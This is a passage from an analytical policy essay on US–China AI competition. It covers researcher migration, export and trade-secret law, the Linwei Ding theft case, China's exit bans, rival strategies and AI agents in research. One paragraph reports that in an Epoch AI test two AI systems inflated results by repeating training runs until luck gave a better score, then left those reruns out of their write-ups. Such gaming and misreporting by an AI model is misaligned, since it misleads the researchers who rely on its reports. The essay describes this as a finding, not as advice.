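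No published study isolates the effect of these policies on AI researchers. The AI Index's net flow was already falling before 2025, so the H-1B fee can't have started the decline. The NeurIPS results for 2025 also reflect earlier decisions, since most doctoral students who published that year had chosen their universities before Trump returned to office. The pandemic and the growth of China's AI industry influenced those decisions too. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma describes the shift as both a push from America and a pull from China. Both probably contributed, but nobody has measured how much each did. The effects of the 2025 and 2026 measures should become clearer around 2030, when students now choosing where to study finish their doctorates.

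Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research. Under Tadepalli's formula, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 when computing power stays the same, losing all of them would slow American algorithmic progress by roughly 15 to 20 percent, or about two months every year. Losing a tenth of them would slow it by less than a week a year. The formula treats all researchers as equally good, so it would understate the loss if those who left were the best.

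## Controls on people: knowledge exports, insider security and exit bans

A researcher who leaves an AI company may take its secrets along. American law lets people change employers and countries freely, so it protects the secrets by limiting what some foreign employees may see and by punishing anyone who takes files. China's government can go further under a regulation in force since September 2026, which lets it stop engineers from leaving the country if they have broken its technology-export rules.

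### The deemed-export rule in three cases

The deemed-export rule, the main American limit on what foreign employees may see, treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) explain that the export's destination is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in Shanghai who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. The rule covers human-readable source code but not the object code that a computer runs.

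According to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, an employer must apply for a licence if two things are true:

1. It intends to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States.
2. Sending the same technology to that person's home country would require a licence.

Under the rule, a company can hire any foreigner with permission to work, but it may need a licence before that person opens certain files.

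A Chinese citizen on a work visa at an American chip company can read the design files for a restricted AI processor without an export licence. The eCFR's *Regional stability*, the section of the regulations that contains the AI chip controls, waives the licence requirement for this kind of access, called a deemed export. The waiver also covers technology for high-bandwidth memory and for the chipmaking tools restricted under the same controls. The engineer would still need a licence to send the files to someone in China.

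BIS is stricter about gate-all-around transistors, which chipmakers use in their newest manufacturing processes. A Chinese national needs a licence to see the technology for developing or producing chips that use them, unless a separate general licence applies.

If the same person moves to an AI laboratory and reads the unpublished source code it uses for training, they normally need no licence. Such training methods aren't on the control list, so the code falls into a catch-all category called EAR99. However, BIS says that an employee on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List needs a licence even for uncontrolled technology, because sharing it with the employee also counts as a transfer to the employer. An engineer on leave from Z.ai would therefore need a licence to read the training code, but would not need one if they had resigned a week earlier.

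The rule doesn't apply to American citizens, permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum, so they can read both the chip designs and the training code.

| | Design files for a restricted AI chip | Gate-all-around technology | Unpublished training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | No licence, because BIS waives it | Licence, unless a general licence applies | No licence, because the code isn't on the control list |
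| Permanent resident | Outside the rule | Outside the rule | Outside the rule |

The rule therefore does not cover most of the knowledge that makes an AI researcher valuable to a competitor, including training methods, failed experiments and a sense of what to try next. Even the control on model weights, which BIS never enforced, exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's foreign employees in June 2026, but for only 18 days and only for two families of models.

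Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have also needed a licence to help factories in China make advanced chips. No equivalent rule covers training language models for a Chinese company, unless the work supports certain weapons or military-intelligence uses.

### Trade secrets, contracts and California

Trade-secret law covers far more AI knowledge than export law does, and it applies regardless of nationality. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A training method can qualify even if it appears on no government list.

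Under American criminal law, theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison for each count. *Economic espionage* carries up to 15 years, but prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Companies can also sue in federal court under a 2016 law.

These laws cover people whom the deemed-export rule does not, including US citizens. Chenguang Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China, took more than 3,600 files from a California company, including designs for sensors that detect missile launches. He was sentenced to 46 months in prison for the theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*.

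Trade-secret law doesn't cover an employee's general skill, which is hard to separate from secrets when someone has spent five years training language models. A researcher who steals a design document has clearly broken the law, but one who leaves with a good sense of which experiments will fail usually hasn't, although that knowledge may be worth more to the new employer.

Confidentiality agreements have a similar weakness. They make it easier to prove that an employee knew something was secret, but the company still has to discover the leak. If the former employee now works in Beijing, an American court can award damages that the company may never collect.

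A *non-compete clause* avoids the problem of proof because it bars a person from joining a competitor for a set time, whatever that person knows. California has refused to enforce such clauses against employees since 1872, with few exceptions. Since 2024 it has treated them as void even if the employee signed in another state. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there, so a researcher can leave one of them and join another immediately.

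Other places give employers more power to keep staff from joining competitors. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some staff in Britain from working for competitors for up to a year while paying their salaries. Chinese law permits non-competes of up to two years for senior staff and others with access to secrets, if the former employer compensates them.

Many AI secrets would be obsolete after a year's delay, so non-competes could protect them quite well. But California's ban on non-competes has probably helped its AI industry overall. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that free movement between employers helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, where courts enforced non-competes. Dropping the ban might do little to slow leaks to China, since a Chinese employer could ignore a clause that only an American court would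 enforce.

### Security inside the company

Companies can also limit the damage that any employee could do. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of the Google engineer Linwei Ding describes Google's precautions in detail, partly because prosecutors had to show that the company had tried to protect its secrets:

- Employees needed a badge to enter buildings, and some floors were open only to certain staff.
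- Only employees whose work required particular sensitive files could reach them, a restriction known as *need-to-know*.
- Software logged certain transfers of data out of the network.
- An alert went out if someone used a badge in one place and logged in from another.
- Google automatically limited network access for employees travelling to countries such as China, Iran and North Korea.
- Every employee signed a confidentiality agreement and received security training.

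This is a serious programme for a private company. It resembles the middle of RAND's five security levels, although the indictment doesn't show that Google met every requirement for any level.

*Vetting*, or checking a person's history and connections, is another common precaution, but a check at hiring misses anything that happens later. Google hired Ding in 2019, and the Chinese start-up offered him a job three years later. A company would have to repeat its checks to catch a later offer like that, and most employers can't see the intelligence that governments use to vet their own staff. American law also forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, so a company can't reject everyone with roots in China. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of using export rules to justify unnecessary demands on non-citizens.

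### The Linwei Ding case

Ding worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres, so he had a legitimate reason to open many of the files he took. On 21 May 2022 he began copying their contents into the Notes application on his company laptop. He turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. This got around Google's monitoring, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. The uploads continued for almost a year.

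The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built with graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a network card that speeds up communication between machines. The original indictment listed more than 500 files. By the trial, prosecutors had raised the total to 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* refers to more than 2,000 pages, which may be only those that contained the trade secrets.

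In June 2022 a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. He spent nearly five months in China that winter and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had also founded his own company, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either company. That November he sent a document to a Zhisuan group on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. It included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform.

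Google discovered most of this late:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2023 | Ding uploads more files to another personal account, and Google detects it |
| 8 December | He tells an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
| 14 December | He books a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January |
| 26 December | He resigns |
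| 29 December | Google learns that he has presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, locks his laptop and finds the earlier uploads |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home, the day before his flight |

Google therefore took 19 months to find the first upload, and found it only after learning about the Beijing presentation. Its investigators also found camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. Google's alert compared badge scans with logins, but it couldn't identify who was holding the badge.

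A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding had intended to benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains. At an earlier hearing, Chhabria had noted that the thefts ended in spring 2023, but the evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. Prosecutors replied that Ding had followed one continuous plan and had downloaded the files to his own computer in December. Chhabria told them they had not presented that download to the jury as a theft.

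On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today (2026), *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google*).

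The theft may have done China little good. Ding's lawyers said he never carried out his plans, and nothing in the court documents shows that a Chinese company built a working system from Google's files. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This should not reassure Google, because even a disorganised thief got past its monitoring for almost a year. Ding also pitched a company built on the stolen files at a public investor conference, which a trained spy would probably not have done.

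### The recorder at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on a charge of hiding a recording device in the company's executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and no court has tested the allegations.

*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the criminal complaint. OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier and that its contents were encrypted. The complaint alleges that the engineer had no authority to attend meetings in that room and had used a company tool to ask where OpenAI executives met. According to the complaint, the engineer entered the room on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television, and security staff found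 a second, similar recorder in the engineer's bag.

According to the Justice Department, executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and work with governments. OpenAI said it saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. If the allegations are true, the device could have recorded two days of such conversations without setting off any alarm on the company's network. The deemed-export rule barely applies to such a case, since most of what executives discuss isn't on a control list.

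### China's Order No. 841

China's new regulation on leaving and entering the country, State Council Order No. 841, took effect on 15 September 2026. The State Council, China's cabinet, approved it on 29 June and published it on 31 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Most of its 19 articles concern ordinary matters such as false visa applications and travel agencies.

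Its provisions on exit bans cover three groups of Chinese citizens. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explain who can ban them and for how long:

| Reason for the ban | Who decides | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Unlawful conduct abroad that endangers national security or interests | The competent authority | Six months to three years after returning to China |
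| Breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The Ministry of Commerce and other State Council departments | No fixed term |

The third reason, in Article 4, is the one that matters for AI. As written, it is fairly narrow. Officials must find both a violation and a possible danger to industrial or technological security, and Song and Guan stress that officials may not ban someone merely because of their job or employer. Officials must normally give written notice of the facts, the legal basis and the ways to appeal.

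Officials can still apply it broadly. China's list of restricted technologies includes some AI methods, such as personalised recommendation, and an engineer could break the rules without carrying any files across the border. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether conversations, remote access and cloud storage could count as transfers. They also advise special care with AI researchers, employees joining foreign competitors and teams moving abroad together. Officials don't have to give notice in matters of national security or criminal investigation, which could easily include a dispute over advanced AI.

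The Exit and Entry Administration Law already let the government impose exit bans for national security reasons. Order No. 841 makes that power more explicit and connects it to technology exports. This gives companies a clearer warning and gives officials a published rule to cite when they stop an engineer from leaving.

### Travel approvals and the sale of Manus

China was already restricting AI researchers' travel before the order, often less formally. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon after that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. By 2026, some staff at private AI companies reportedly needed official approval to go abroad, and the requirement could extend to their families.

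These approvals could affect far more people than Article 4, because a formal ban requires a violation, while an employee may need permission just for working on something important. Including families makes the restriction stronger, because a researcher whose children must stay in China is less likely to remain abroad after a conference. The government has published no general rule for private AI companies, so outsiders can't tell how many employees need approval or how often officials refuse it.

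The sale of Manus showed Beijing how quickly a whole team could leave. Its Chinese founders moved the headquarters of the company, which makes software agents that carry out tasks for users, to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion, according to press reports. China's commerce ministry began examining whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports and foreign investment. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had told two of the founders not to leave China, and in April the government ordered the companies to undo the sale.

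Manus's headquarters and much of its staff were outside China by then, so control over the founders gave Beijing bargaining power that its export rules alone might not have provided. The dispute plausibly influenced Article 4, which appeared three months later. But Song and Guan report that officials gave other reasons for the regulation as a whole, namely the safety of citizens abroad, the entry of foreigners and the business of travel intermediaries.

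Blocking the sale may keep one team's work from Meta, but it also gives the next founders a reason to leave earlier. A start-up that registers in Singapore before writing any code has little Chinese technology to export. Researchers abroad may hesitate to return if they could later need permission to attend a conference or visit family overseas. Travel limits also cut Chinese laboratories off from informal conversations with foreign colleagues, which are one of the easiest ways to learn about new methods.

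### The China Initiative and other costs

The United States has also had trouble with controls on people. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and trade-secret theft. MIT Technology Review examined 77 of its cases in late 2021 and found that only 19 included charges under the main law on those crimes. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese funding or jobs from American agencies. Almost 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted by then.

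Several of the best-known cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against the MIT professor Gang Chen in January 2022. The department ended the initiative a month later. In another of the initiative's cases, a judge acquitted the state-owned Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua after a trial without a jury, the Daily Journal reported. Other cases succeeded. A jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aircraft-engine technology, and he received a 20-year sentence.

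Prosecuting companies in China is difficult even without the initiative's problems. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic-espionage case against the state-owned Pangang Group, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026).

The initiative probably also drove some scientists away. Yu Xie and colleagues found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 percent after it began, and that about two thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better jobs in China may explain part of the rise, and the figure covers scientists in all fields. Most established AI researchers of Chinese origin stayed in America, so the increase started from a low base. Still, the government itself caused the loss of any scientist who left because of an unfounded investigation.

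A rule that excluded all Chinese nationals from American AI research would do far more harm. By the rough formula in the last section, losing their work would slow American algorithmic progress by about two months every year. To be worthwhile, the rule would have to prevent leaks that helped Chinese developers by more than two months every year. It would also miss anyone in Gong's position and treat thousands of honest people as suspects.

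Narrower measures burden researchers less. Limiting who can download large collections of design files inconveniences few of them, and checking for unusual uploads affects everyone equally. Under constant monitoring, people who expect their employer to read every message may stop writing down half-formed ideas, or move to a laboratory that monitors them less.

### What each government can do

The United States has tried something like an exit ban before. In 1950 officials accused Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, of Communist ties and revoked his security clearance. They kept him from leaving the country for five years, hoping his knowledge would become outdated. He then moved to China and led the development of its first missiles. The delay made some of his knowledge obsolete, but it didn't reduce his ability, and it ended any chance that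 he would choose to work for the United States.

American regulations still let officials stop a foreigner from leaving the country if that person seems likely to disclose defence secrets, but merely knowing how a private company trains its models is not grounds for stopping anyone. A court can take a defendant's passport only after a criminal case begins.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
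| Stop a researcher from leaving | In narrow cases, such as a criminal prosecution or defence secrets | After a technology-export violation, for an open-ended period |
| Require approval for foreign trips | Mainly for people with security clearances | Reportedly for staff at some private AI companies |
| Delay a move to a competitor | Not by contract in California | By contract, for up to two years |
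| Punish theft of trade secrets | Up to 10 years in prison per count | Up to 10 years, or more for spying for foreigners |

China's advantage is mainly in keeping people inside its borders. It can do much less about Chinese researchers who already live in America, except by pressuring their relatives in China. An exit ban also can't stop an engineer in Hangzhou from explaining a method over an encrypted call.

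American companies are most exposed when someone who remembers how their models work leaves lawfully. An employee can resign from a laboratory in San Francisco, fly to Beijing and join a Chinese developer without breaking any rule. The law still forbids that person to reveal trade secrets, but the former employer has almost no way to find out what they tell their new colleagues.

The second large risk is an insider who has permission to read the files and copies them in small amounts, as Ding did. Better monitoring could catch more such cases, because copying leaves records. It does much less to protect what an engineer remembers or tells a friend. To protect that knowledge, a laboratory has to rely on limiting how many people have it and giving them good reasons to stay.

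## Four rival answers: chips first, secrets first, people first, or fewer controls

A government that wants its country to stay ahead in AI could concentrate on withholding chips from rivals, guarding training methods, attracting researchers, or dropping restrictions so that its companies grow faster. It can do several of these at once, but they sometimes conflict. Constant monitoring protects methods but drives some researchers away, and a ban on chip sales takes revenue from the companies that will design the next chips. Each priority has serious supporters, but most of their arguments assume that people do AI research, and AI systems are doing more and more of it.

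### Chips first

Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security calls computing power the most effective lever the United States has over AI worldwide, according to CNAS (2025). Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he became convinced between 2018 and 2020 that computing power was "the fulcrum", when researchers found that models improve predictably with more of it. The argument has four premises:

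1. Developers need a great deal of computing power to build and run the best AI.
2. The United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips, and China would need years to replace them.
3. Officials can keep chips from a rival more easily than they can keep ideas or people.
4. The United States can make good use of the delay.

If all four are true, chips deserve the most protection.

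Buchanan thinks the best objection is that even a strict rule may not keep chips from China, because BIS is short of money and Chinese companies can buy through subsidiaries. He replies that the government can build the capacity to enforce it, and says the Biden administration probably hired more than a thousand people for AI work in 2023 and 2024. That is only partly reassuring, because AI specialists in other departments don't inspect servers in countries such as Malaysia. The smuggling estimates suggest that the objection is serious. But his premise compares chips with other inputs, and a leaky rule on chips can still withhold more than any rule on ideas.

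The claim that America will use the delay well gets less attention, although Buchanan says a country that wastes the time gets "zero points". He divides the competition into building the best models, spreading them abroad, and using them for defence and intelligence. Computing power helps mainly with the first, and the country that invents a technology may not use it best. Britain and France invented the tank during the First World War, but Germany used it far better at the start of the Second. CNAS also thinks restrictions aren't enough and wants partnerships with the Gulf states, India, Brazil and close allies. Both therefore hold that chips are the best lever, but not that controlling them would decide the competition.

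Chip controls could also be worthwhile for reasons that don't depend on AI progress. Buchanan recalls that officials defended the original controls by pointing to nuclear weapons and code-breaking, which use the same chips.

### Secrets first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the United States was protecting chips while giving away something more valuable. His case runs as follows:

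1. Better algorithms contribute about as much to AI progress as more computing power.
2. The leading American companies have stopped publishing their best methods, which could give them an advantage worth 10 to 100 times as much compute.
3. They guard those methods badly.
4. Strict security would keep the methods from China at an acceptable cost to research.

He estimated that export controls made compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese developers, but that American companies leaked methods worth just as much. Later evidence strengthens the claim about algorithms, especially Kaplan's statement that algorithms have been the main source of recent gains in capability.

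The estimate of 10 to 100 times is much less well supported. Aschenbrenner assumed that algorithms become about 3.2 times as efficient each year, so a 10- to 100-fold advantage represents two to four years of progress. If American methods are only four months ahead, that lead is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as much compute (3.2^(1/3)). He expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but by 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind.

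Aschenbrenner answers that leaks are probably the main way China could stay competitive. If so, a small gap reflects companies' poor security and is weak evidence of what their methods would be worth if better protected. That could be true, but the best-documented case doesn't fit it well. He named reinforcement learning as one of the breakthroughs that most needed protection. DeepSeek published its own reasoning method about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and nobody has shown that it stole OpenAI's.

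Critics also say that strict security would slow American research too much. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. A company that accepts a 10 percent slowdown on its own loses ground to its American competitors, but the country benefits if they all accept it, because slightly slower progress is better than an advantage that disappears at once. His comparison assumes that nearly everything leaks without new security and nearly nothing leaks with it, and the real difference is probably smaller. He is more convincing when he argues that companies should tighten security gradually, since a sudden crackdown during a crisis would disrupt research much more.

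It's also unclear whether companies can keep methods secret at all. Aschenbrenner points out that trading firms such as Jane Street keep their advantage even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. But trading firms commonly use non-compete clauses, which California won't enforce. His more practical suggestion is for each company to closely vet and monitor the few dozen people who need to know exactly how a new method works, without doing the same to thousands of other employees.

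### People first

Hardly anyone argues that talent matters more than everything else. Sheehan and Zhuang come close when they call America's pool of researchers and engineers one of its strongest long-term advantages, but they also credit the country with a major edge in chips. To put people first, the argument needs a bolder opening premise:

1. People design the chips, invent the methods and build the datasets, so talent produces every other advantage.
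2. Many of the best people in American AI came from abroad, especially from China.
3. Attracting such people does more for the United States than restricting them would.

On this view, easier visas and better research grants should come before new restrictions.

Talent produces the other advantages over several decades, but not in a few years. China has many excellent engineers but still has no extreme ultraviolet machines. Moonshot has some of the world's best researchers but may still have to delay Kimi K4 for lack of computing power.

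A supporter could reply by citing the history of TSMC. Its founder, Morris Chang, was born in China and spent 25 years at the American company Texas Instruments before he moved to Taiwan and started TSMC in 1987. Washington's influence over the chip supply today depends partly on where one engineer went four decades ago. The example shows that the benefits can take a long time, so it is a better argument for a long-term talent policy than for neglecting chips now.

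One objection to the claim that attracting people beats restricting them is that even generous American visas would leave Chinese companies with plenty of researchers. More than half of DeepSeek's authors with known affiliations had spent their whole careers in China. Recruitment is therefore a poor way to deprive China of talent, but an American laboratory still benefits from a good recruit even if China has thousands more. Each recruit could also leak secrets, but excluding them all would probably harm American AI more than the leaks would.

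Sheehan and Zhuang recommend an "all of the above" strategy that includes more money for high schools, research grants and predictable visas. Visas could help within a year or two, while today's high-school students won't train frontier models for about a decade. This strategy conflicts mainly with Aschenbrenner's plan for guarding secrets. At its strictest, that plan would have everyone in research work in shielded rooms, with constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Some people would accept those conditions for important work and very high pay, but a foreign student choosing between San Francisco and Shanghai might not.

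### Fewer controls

American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* makes a fuller case against broad controls. The consultancy's co-founder, Robert O'Brien, was national security adviser in the first Trump administration. Nvidia, which has an obvious interest in the outcome, makes a similar argument.

1. The country that innovates fastest and persuades most of the world to use its AI will gain the most economic and military power.
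2. Export controls slow China only slightly, because Chinese companies adapt and develop substitutes.
3. Controls cost American companies customers, which slows both innovation and adoption.

It follows that Washington should restrict a product only where a specific security risk clearly outweighs the lost exports.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) supports the claim that Chinese companies adapt, citing smuggling, more efficient algorithms and the growing usefulness of small models. Its main example, DeepSeek, is a weak one because the company trained V3 on chips that calculated as fast as the ones Washington had banned. Unlike American Global Strategies, Chatham House wants governments to add layers of control, including limits on training compute, limits on what and how much customers may ask a model, and identity checks for cloud users. Together,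 these would be harder for a rival to evade than a chip ban alone.

The claim that American companies lose customers because of export controls is weakest while chips are scarce. If Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes, a ban mostly changes who gets the chips. A server that doesn't go to Shanghai could run an American model for customers in Brazil. Beijing discouraged purchases of some permitted Nvidia chips in 2025, so Washington can't recover the Chinese market just by repealing its rules.

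American Global Strategies is more worried about what happens later. It expects that within a few years China could export a complete package of chips, cloud services and models to developing countries. Sales to the customers Nvidia loses now would help pay for it, as in the argument that controls backfire. But Chinese developers already win users abroad with free models, which better chips would help them improve. A government that cares most about worldwide adoption of American AI therefore also has a reason to withhold chips from those developers.

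Frequent rule changes make it harder for Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese suppliers to plan, so steadier rules would help them, whether strict or loose. Chatham House notes that the Trump administration scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule and relaxed controls on the H200 while putting a 25 percent tariff on it. Meanwhile, Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that their AI chips stay in authorised locations. American Global Strategies wants to keep AI export controls under presidential authority so that they can change with circumstances, which would probably make them less predictable.

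### When AI systems do the research

AI agents now do part of the research at American laboratories. If they could do all of it, chips would supply the research labour as well as the computing for experiments, and a thief who copied the model weights would have a copy of the research team.

Tadepalli's formula, in which the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, gives a rough idea of the effect. If agents replace people, and a country with twice as many chips can run twice as many agents, then labour also grows in proportion to compute, and the exponents add up to 1.

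| What a country loses | Speed of progress if people do the research | Speed if agents do all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Half its chips | 73% of the earlier speed | 50% |
| Half its researchers | 68% | 100% |
| Four fifths of its chips | 48% | 20% |

The calculation assumes that the agents are as good after the loss as before, and that the country still splits its chips between agents and experiments in the same proportion. If so, full automation would make chip controls much more powerful and the loss of researchers much less serious.

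Stolen weights would also become more valuable. Aschenbrenner thought stealing GPT-4 would do little for China, but he most feared the theft of an automated AI researcher. Under Tadepalli's formula, a rival that used stolen agents to double the productivity of its research labour would make algorithmic progress about 46 percent faster (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46), which is more than any company could gain by hiring a few people.

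The thief would still need chips to run the copies. The median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. If all were H100s, they could run at most 4,000 copies of a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Each copy could work on several tasks at once, so even a country under chip controls could run more agents than DeepSeek has authors. The largest known American data centre could run about ten times as many. Chip controls would therefore limit the damage from a theft but not prevent it entirely.

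### Nearly half of the shorter tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some of the best evidence of how far automation has gone. The company estimates that in October its agents finished, without help, 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

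These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they don't mean that agents do 46 percent of OpenAI's research. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, and some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

Results also vary widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded in 79 percent of their checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Researchers delegated very little high-level planning to them.

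OpenAI's figures support the claim that AI progress depends on computing power. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. Agents also help people run more experiments, and by mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company therefore needs chips for both the agents and the experiments they help run.

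The evidence on talent is mixed. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically trade for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40 percent. This suggests agents can already replace much human work, though employees may misjudge how well they would manage with fewer colleagues. But interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement and said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining.

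Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* explains that tasks that are hard to automate could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time. This is another example of the weakest-link model. Agents could make the few people who choose good research directions more valuable, because each would direct much more work, but would reduce the value of people who mainly check training runs.

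Some tacit knowledge may also become easier to steal. Fortune reports that several OpenAI teams stopped holding office hours for researchers because agents now handle much of the troubleshooting. A thief who copied an agent and the internal documents it uses could get some of the same help. This supports Aschenbrenner's emphasis on security, but it makes protecting weights and internal tools more important relative to protecting methods.

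### The method that agents couldn't rediscover

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a more demanding test by Epoch AI. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a model after pretraining. People had recently published such a method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI system had seen the SDPO paper or could search the internet. Each had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments using up to 3,000 GPU-hours and interpret the results.

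Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. The figure fell to 15 percent after Owen and Bye accounted for how much Sol's method slowed training and excluded gains that didn't count. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 found no useful improvement.

Both systems also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 even described getting a luckier result as the only purpose of its reruns. It hardly mentioned them when it wrote up its results, and Sol left its own out. A laboratory would have to check such work carefully, which would use up some of the time the agents were supposed to save researchers.

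Newer systems that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried it and dropped it after several bad results. Fable 5 fell short even when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text, so the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

This weakens the assumption that more chips can replace researchers. Running a thousand copies of an agent doesn't help much if they all settle on the same poor idea. The test also needed little hardware, since four chips can supply 3,000 GPU-hours in about a month. The 760 H100s that a Chinese company can rent abroad without a licence could run about 180 such projects in that time. So chip controls wouldn't stop a Chinese laboratory from running this kind of search, although they could limit larger tests.

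The result suggests that a secret method is valuable, because a rival's agents wouldn't quickly rediscover it. But if agents can't make full use of a method even when they have the paper, a thief who steals only a description still needs good engineers, which supports protecting and attracting people, at least for now.

Owen and Bye tested only one method, so their result may not hold for others, but other studies offer similar evidence. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that agents in CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project, wrote research papers that the human authors grading them rejected. By contrast, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the systems in Epoch AI's test, had trained a smaller model called Luna after pretraining, according to The Decoder. Using established methods is apparently much easier for agents than inventing new ones. OpenAI's figures and Epoch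 AI's test are compatible because a system can finish many separate tasks and still fail at a whole research project.

The difference may not last. METR, a non-profit, tests publicly available AI systems for abilities useful in AI research. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Owen and Bye also say that recent models do far better than models from a year ago would have.

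### How automation affects the case for fewer controls

Faster research would support the claim that innovation matters most. The Rundown AI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, probably mostly because of help from AI. At that rate, a developer would pull nearly 11 months further ahead each year of a rival still improving at the old rate. No chip control has produced an effect that large. But METR's range runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times, the assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and Chinese developers use AI agents too.

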